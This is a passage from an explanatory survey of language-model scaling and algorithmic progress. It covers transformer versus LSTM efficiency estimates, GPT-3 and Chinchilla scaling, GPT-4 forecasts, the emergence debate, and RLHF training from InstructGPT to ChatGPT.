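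The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the rate is mostly an artifact of the method. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and after that only make them larger. An analysis like that of Ho and colleagues would find another tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in that time.

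Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. In the worked example above, that growth alone raises the new method's gain by about 50% a year. An analysis that assumes the same slope for every architecture will tend to attribute this increase to the publication date.

The same effect explains why, as transformers get larger each year, their measured advantage over the LSTM grows but their advantage over an ordinary transformer does not. A recent design is a better baseline for measuring how fast methods are improving now, because the rate measured against the LSTM can be high even if methods have stopped improving.

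Byrnes guesses that better learning methods, apart from the transformer and the correction to how compute is divided, have contributed a factor of about 10 since 2018. He counts better data, software tuned to particular chips, longer contexts and post-training separately. As a rough check, he uses nanochat, a model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for software tuning and 8 for data.

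Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, and the split is a guess. One commenter objected that recent models use dozens of techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and estimated that a single newer optimizer doubles efficiency. A co-author replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023. Even for that period the study's explanation is incomplete, because its total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

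Forethought considers what would happen if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute budgets were growing, with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOPs. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing budgets and about every 13 months at constant compute. Most of the gain at constant compute comes from the switch to transformers, so progress would have been much slower still without it.

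Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would be more effective than people had assumed, because algorithmic progress would weaken the cap more slowly. Trying to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing would be less effective. Forethought doesn't conclude that future progress at constant compute must be slow, since larger budgets may reveal worthwhile methods that nobody could have identified at smaller ones.

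### How reliable is the difference in slope?

By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs. The extrapolation to 2023 extends to a budget more than 100,000 times larger. Even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until several times 10^17 FLOPs.

To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed and changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction. The 2023 total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without the fixed loss, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but that version also moves the curves away from the data and exaggerates the uncertainty. The exponents differ by 0.026, and the statistical error in each is at most 0.001, so a 25% error in that difference would probably have to come from poor training settings, an unusual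 dataset or a failure of the power law at larger scales.

The total also changed as Gundlach and colleagues revised the study. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the current figure.

Poor settings may well have held the LSTM back. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, that drop would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which equals the transformer's whole measured advantage at a loss of 5.3. The researchers found this improvement, but they took most of the other LSTM settings from earlier work and didn't tune them at every size. One of these settings passed error signals back through only 32 tokens during training, which may have made longer patterns harder to learn. Poor settings would make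 the measured slope too shallow if they hurt large LSTMs more than small ones, but wouldn't change it if they hurt all sizes equally.

The largest LSTM also had an unusually small recurrent layer. With 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it used about 19 of its 20.5 million parameters to represent the vocabulary, which left little more than one million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had roughly 16 million parameters in its layers. A slope measured on such LSTMs may not hold for models whose recurrent layers contain most of the parameters.

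Other choices probably favored the LSTM, such as the use of 128-token passages, which leave little room for the transformer's advantage on long texts. Independent studies also support a steeper curve for the transformer. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, LSTMs improved more slowly with size than transformers did, and Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs at modeling speech sounds. In translation, however, Yamini Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that architecture had little effect on the scaling exponent.

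Recurrence by itself probably doesn't cause a shallow slope. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest budget was 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents relating loss to compute were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM, in a fit that doesn't subtract irreducible loss. Even if this difference is real, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would change their relative efficiency by less than a factor of two.

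The xLSTM differs a lot from the LSTMs of 2017. Developers can train its recurrent layers in parallel, and these alternate with feed-forward layers, as attention layers do in a transformer. Beck and colleagues mostly used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, and the xLSTM's advantage grew with longer texts. Three of the five authors were also affiliated with NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. The similar slopes are still good evidence that a redesigned recurrent network can scale about as well as a transformer in terms of loss. But loss doesn't show whether such a network can look up details in a long prompt, a task on which other networks with a fixed-size state did badly.

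### What a small experiment could have shown in 2017

The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues had trained their large transformer using about as much chip time on the previous generation of chips. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore have run a similar comparison at the time.

A test at one small scale would have shown that transformers were better, but not by how much at larger scales. Someone who measured a gain of 7.9 and assumed it was constant would have predicted the same gain for 2023, which is about 45 times too low if the extrapolated 352 is right. Tests at several sizes would probably have revealed the steeper curve and led to a much better estimate. But a 25% error in the difference between the slopes could still have made the estimated 2023 total about seven times too low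 or eleven times too high.

Researchers had little reason to run these tests. Hestness and colleagues had just reported that a better design doesn't change the slope. The billion-word benchmark, a natural choice for the test, consists of shuffled sentences, so it has little long-range context for attention to use. Some scale-dependent methods even look harmful in small tests, which would lead most researchers to drop them. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-type models at two sizes, the techniques they had classed as compute-dependent hurt performance at the smaller size and only about matched the baseline at the larger one.

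Forecasting the gain for 2023 would also have required foreseeing compute budgets. The estimate of 352 assumes more than 500 times as much compute as Vaswani and colleagues used for their large German translation model. Forethought argues that growing compute also makes a scale-dependent method harder to overlook, and imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so the discovery would have been easier to make and would have caused a larger jump.

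## GPT-3 and GPT-4: predictable loss, less predictable skills

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the transformer and greatly increased the compute, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 show how much a scaling trend can predict when the architecture stays the same. The trend predicted the loss of both models well. Particular skills were harder to predict, and OpenAI published few predictions about them in advance.

### GPT-3's uneven gains

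In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens and used GPT-2's design, except that some attention layers covered mostly nearby tokens. The power law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* held over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

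Brown and colleagues also thought it plausible that learning a task from examples in the prompt would improve strongly with scale, because it draws on many abilities stored in the parameters. They tested each model with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The average score on 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt contained no examples and faster when it contained many, which matched the direction of their hypothesis.

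The average conceals large differences between tasks. These are scores in percent, with many examples in the prompt:

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
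| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Someone who knew the first three trivia scores could have made a decent guess at the other two, but nothing in the first three addition scores suggested that the next model would get more than half the sums right. The apparent jump in multiplication in the last column is partly due to the spacing of the model sizes, since the last step multiplies the number of parameters by 13 while the others roughly double it. The jump in addition is harder to explain this way, because it came when the model only doubled in size.

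GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit addition problems right, and memorization doesn't explain this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was working out the sums.

The scores also depended on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15% of two-digit sums right with an instruction alone and 73% with a single example. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, giving examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by about 10. A researcher who had tried this format only on small models would have rejected it.

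Some skills hardly improved. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had warned that a smoothly falling loss might hide qualitative changes in ability, but it offered no way to predict which abilities would change.

### The Chinchilla correction

GPT-3 was so large because of a rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for dividing compute between model size and data. Under the rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this rule. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion,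 yet both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the rule by training more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. One was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Compute is about 6·N·D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest at the point where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Solving for that point gives

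N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both N and D should grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so with ten times the compute, a model should have about three times as many parameters and train on about three times as much text.

The two rules give similar model sizes over a small range of compute, but the gap widens as the range grows. If they give the same size at one compute budget, then at 1,000 times that budget the older rule gives a model 155 times as large, and the newer one a model about 32 times as large.

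Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and took some losses from partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. A run whose schedule ended at that point would have reached a lower loss. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have. This distorted the results most for small budgets and made the best model size appear to grow too fast as compute increased. Kaplan's group also used much smaller models, and the relationship between compute and the best size bends slightly at larger scales. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues pointed to further details that affect small models most, including which parameters to count and how to tune models of different sizes.

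In the original paper, Kaplan's group also estimated how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text. They found that this amount grows as C^0.54, close to the later correction. They also noticed that their laws would contradict each other at around 10^24 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, because the predicted loss would be lower than the recommended amount of data allowed. They suggested that transformers might reach their maximum performance near that point. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly a third of the central estimate. The contradiction mostly disappears if data grows as the square root of compute, because the loss allowed by the data then falls with an exponent of 0.048, almost the same as the 0.050 in the law for compute.

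To test their rule at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On a difficult reading test, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%, but both scored 81.8% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and a slightly different mix of data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of model size and the amount of training data.

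Ho and colleagues estimated that the new rule gave a compute-equivalent gain of a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, this gain depends on scale, but it required no change in architecture.

GPT-3's loss fell on the predicted curve even though its training recipe was wasteful. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should train on about 4 trillion tokens, more than 12 times as many as GPT-3 used. An accurate loss forecast shows that a recipe scales as expected, but a better recipe may still exist.

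### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer. It doesn't disclose the model's size, training compute or architectural details, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from compute alone. The report does describe two forecasts OpenAI made before training finished.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. The prediction was very accurate. The smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. Read literally, this makes 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute the minimum and allows larger models, but the abstract gives 1/1,000 as the upper limit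 for both forecasts, so the phrase probably means 1/10,000 or less.

The second forecast was for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and used models with no more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the results over a group of problems, and found approximately

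−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

For example, suppose the left side is 4 for a small model and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then starts at 1.8% and rises to 6%, 14% and 25% over three such increases. Although the pass rate grows quickly, the left side changes smoothly, so a forecaster can extrapolate it.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

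This method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI could measure low pass rates by sampling many attempts, but a problem that a small model never solves provides no data to extrapolate from. A new ability would be most surprising on the problems that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did better. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline. Some of the models compared may have been trained differently, so greater compute may not be the only reason for the reversal.

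The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no forecasts of GPT-4's exam results. Its improvement over GPT-3.5, the model before it, varied by test. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On the writing section of a graduate school admissions exam, both models scored 4 out of 6. In competitive programming, both ranked in the bottom 5% of human participants. Pre-training probably accounts for most of the gains, because the base model did about as well as the final one on multiple-choice exam questions.

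### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues listed abrupt rises in performance as emergent abilities. These rises worry forecasters because results from small models don't seem to predict them. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these rises.

As in the earlier example of a ten-token answer, suppose that errors are independent. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of n tokens is fully right with probability p^n. Each row of this table halves the error rate per token:

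| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right | Fifty-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 28% |

The rise appears later and more sudden for longer answers, although the accuracy per token is the same in both columns. OpenAI's use of logarithms addresses this problem, because the logarithm of p^n is n·log(p), which changes gradually when p does.

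Schaeffer's explanation accounts for only part of GPT-3's jump in addition. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits. If every sum had three digits and errors were independent, assumptions that favor Schaeffer, accuracy per digit would be 36%, 45% and 49% for the models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and 82% for the model with 13 billion. Improvement would therefore still speed up abruptly at 13 billion parameters if the models got credit for each correct digit. But Brown and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so the jump could partly be an accident of one training run.

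Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some abilities appear suddenly even under alternative measures. Changing the units also can't explain a reversal like the one on Hindsight Neglect, because two scores that always rise and fall together will reverse together.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns 30% to the right option and 25%, 25% and 20% to the three wrong ones, so it answers correctly. A larger model assigns 40% to the right option but 45% to one of the wrong ones, so it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did. To predict the test score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of each wrong option will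 change.

Schaeffer's argument makes emergence less mysterious, but forecasters still have to predict the score that matters in practice. Someone who wants a working program has little use for one that is 95% correct. A smooth measure helps if forecasters can extrapolate it and convert the result into the practical score. The conversion is easy in the ten-token example only because the errors are independent and every token counts equally.

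### Newer ways to predict test scores

The finding that only 39% of 46 tasks followed a simple trend came from comparing test scores with loss. Lourie and colleagues also found that the result can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, to compare models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on program code.

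Irregular results can come from the choice of models rather than from the task. One group found no trend in scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because its models had losses that were too similar. Another group found a trend using models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may eventually make test scores more predictable.

Predictions might improve if they didn't rely on loss averaged over all tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on records from 144 public training runs. For a new run, the network takes the test scores from the first 20% of training and the probability the language model assigns to each token of a sample text, then predicts the remaining scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curves fitted to average loss had an average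 error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss.

The curves failed badly on unfamiliar models, including one that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Their errors on these models were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. Hu and colleagues' network did much better, but some tasks remained difficult. On BoolQ, its average error was 5.3 points, not far below the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score in the training records. The network also forecasts only the rest of a run that has already begun, which extends the compute by a factor of five, while OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered factors of at least 1,000.

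Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts solutions written by stronger models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) recorded, among other measures, how often the correct next token was among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model was at each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the important steps in a written solution, so this method can detect progress while the test score is still zero.

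Patel and colleagues tried it on 18 models and six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They used results from four tests to choose a combination of measurements, then used it to rank the models on the other two. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. This is consistent with the finding that models with the same training data and loss have similar abilities, because these 18 models came from different families and had different post-training.

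In another experiment, the approach predicted scores later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods. It needs good solutions to learn from, and to rank models, it also needs known scores on related tests. A ranking doesn't show how large the next improvement will be.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues (2026), examined how small an experiment can be by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and testing them on one with 268 million. Lowering the learning rate during training, an issue that had contributed to the mistaken rule of 2020, reduced the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%. Good settings also became easier to find as models grew. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

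Even after careful tuning, small errors add up when researchers extend a loss curve over a long range. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows. They applied this advice to normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer within a manageable range. The original transformer places these layers after each attention or feed-forward step. The small experiments indicated that putting them before each step works better as models grow, a conclusion that originally took researchers years to reach.

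## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: a small amount of training for dialogue

GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic, but people often had to phrase their prompts carefully to get a useful answer. ChatGPT usually did what they asked in ordinary language. The kind of training that made the difference took less than 2% of GPT-3's compute when OpenAI first applied it on a large scale.

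### What a base model does with a request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. When they asked what a list in a short computer program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

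Like any base model, GPT-3 was continuing the text as a web page might, with more assignments or a quiz. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the problem but didn't pick the worst replies. They also note that GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time, so it had some of the ability but didn't use it reliably.

Later base models behave the same way. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models repeat the question, invent further questions, add background information, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

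A better prompt helps a lot. If it begins with a few questions and good answers, another good answer becomes the most likely continuation. Two of the OpenAI researchers competed to find the best opening text for GPT-3, spending an hour each, and the winning text clearly improved its replies. Most people who just want a recipe won't put that much work into a prompt.

### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

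OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, which has the same architecture as GPT-3 but received further training. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had already worked for summarizing text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
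2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. The researchers then trained a separate network with six billion parameters, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

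The reward model gives each answer a single number. Its loss is

loss(θ) = −(1/M)·E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

- θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and r_θ(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x.
- y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other answer in the pair.
- M is the number of pairs in a ranking. Ranking K answers gives M = K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. Dividing by M keeps long rankings from counting for more than short ones.
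- E means the average over all the comparisons.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the reward model assigns a probability of 73% to the contractor's choice, and the pair contributes 0.31 to the average. If it scores three points higher, the probability is 95% and the contribution falls to 0.05. If it scores one point lower, the contribution is 1.31. Training reduces the average, so it raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others.

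In the third step, the researchers adjusted the language model to maximize

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β·log(π_φ(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ·E_pre[log π_φ(x)]

- φ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, and π_φ(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the same answer. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training on demonstrations.
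- E is the average over customers' prompts and the model's own answers to them. E_pre is the average over pieces of text from the pre-training data, where x is the text itself.
- β and γ are fixed numbers that set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For example, if the new model gives an answer 20 times the probability that the starting model gave it, the logarithm is about 3.0. If β is 0.1, this takes 0.3 off the reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments and is most reliable on answers like the ones they ranked. Without it, training could find strange answers that score highly but people would dislike.

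The third term keeps training the model on ordinary text. When the researchers left it out, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Including the term recovered most of the loss, although InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. A stronger drift penalty didn't solve the problem.

### Preferences and cost

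Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given the competition-winning prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

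These comparisons could have favored InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from people already using it and the contractors had also produced its training data. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had produced none of the training data.

Academic benchmarks poorly reflected what customers wanted. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of the resulting models almost 80% of the time. Public collections mostly contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying texts or answering factual questions, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

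Pre-training loss would have been no better a guide. During the first step, the model's loss on demonstrations it hadn't seen began to rise after one pass through the data, but the researchers trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the results.

Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.

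| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | FLOPs | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.6% |

The two tuning stages together took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the pre-training compute. This leaves out the smaller reward model, failed experiments and the contractors' wages.

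Davidson and colleagues estimate that tuning InstructGPT took only 0.31% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. Their figure for the demonstrations, 0.14%, agrees with OpenAI's, so almost all of the difference between the two totals comes from reinforcement learning, which they put at 0.17%. They counted the tokens in the prompts and answers as if each took the same compute as a token in pre-training. Reinforcement learning also involves generating the answers, scoring them and, in this case, training on ordinary text, which probably explains why OpenAI's figure for it is about ten times as high.

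### The steps to ChatGPT

In early 2022, OpenAI finished training a base model from a series it called GPT-3.5. On November 28 it announced text-davinci-003, an RLHF-tuned model for developers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) describes it as reportedly better than earlier models at handling complex instructions and long texts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

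In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) says it trained ChatGPT with the InstructGPT method but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning several times.

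ChatGPT therefore differed from the paper's InstructGPT because it had a newer base model and was trained on conversations. It was also free to use on a public website. The launch post gives no measurements of how much each of these changes contributed.

The people who built ChatGPT didn't think of it as a technical breakthrough. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models for developers were "fundamentally the same technology", perhaps with a small difference due to RLHF. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff saw it as a "research preview", a more polished version of a two-year-old technology that would help them collect feedback. The OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus recalled that they "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

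The public response to ChatGPT surprised OpenAI. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (Heaven, 2023) cites an estimate that it had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch.

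### Did tuning create abilities or bring them out?

If a base model can already do a task with a suitable prompt, tuning has mostly made the ability easier to use. A fair test of tuning therefore compares the tuned model with a well-prompted base model.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on GPT-4, using the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and parts of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Individual results varied much more:

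| Exam | Questions | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AMC 12, a mathematics competition | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |

Many of these exams are short, so a few answers can change the score a lot. The microeconomics score fell by the equivalent of four questions, and the mathematics competition score rose by the equivalent of three. Some of the variation is probably due to chance, since the models' answers involved random sampling.

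OpenAI gave both models several solved problems with explanations before each question, so it never tested the base model on a question alone. It didn't compare the two on essays and other written answers, because its prompts for them probably favored a model that follows instructions. The near-equal averages are good evidence that tuning added little of the knowledge or reasoning these exams test, but they don't show how the base model would have done with an ordinary user.

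A much narrower test gave a similar result. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested how well models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%. At about 6.7 billion, the rates were 8.7% and 5.4%, so model size affected success far more than tuning did.

#### A thousand examples

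If tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, it shouldn't need much data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and how-to articles, and 250 came from hand-written sets.

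The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, and training went through them up to 15 times. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes at most about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to tune the largest InstructGPT.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. But those models were built on different base models from LIMA's, so the results don't isolate the effect of tuning. The comparison with Alpaca isolates it better, because Zhou and colleagues trained their version of Alpaca from the same base model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, so careful selection of examples can evidently matter more than their number.

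LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a dialogue. Adding just 30 dialogues greatly improved this ability, which suggests that ChatGPT needed little new knowledge to hold conversations. LIMA was weaker on safety, responding safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

#### No tuning at all

Lin and colleagues left out the tuning and instead prompted base models with a general instruction and three examples written in the style of a helpful assistant. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the versions their developers had tuned.

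They also tested what tuning changes by having a tuned Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters answer 1,000 prompts and checking which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They were more common near the start of an answer, and once an answer had begun, the base model could usually supply the facts.

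This measure makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because at every position the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far and never had to continue from its own text. Lin and colleagues found differences at 5% to 7% of positions across three pairs of models. In a 200-token answer, that is 10 to 14 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to produce, possibly including the "However" that begins a correction.

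#### Evidence for new skills

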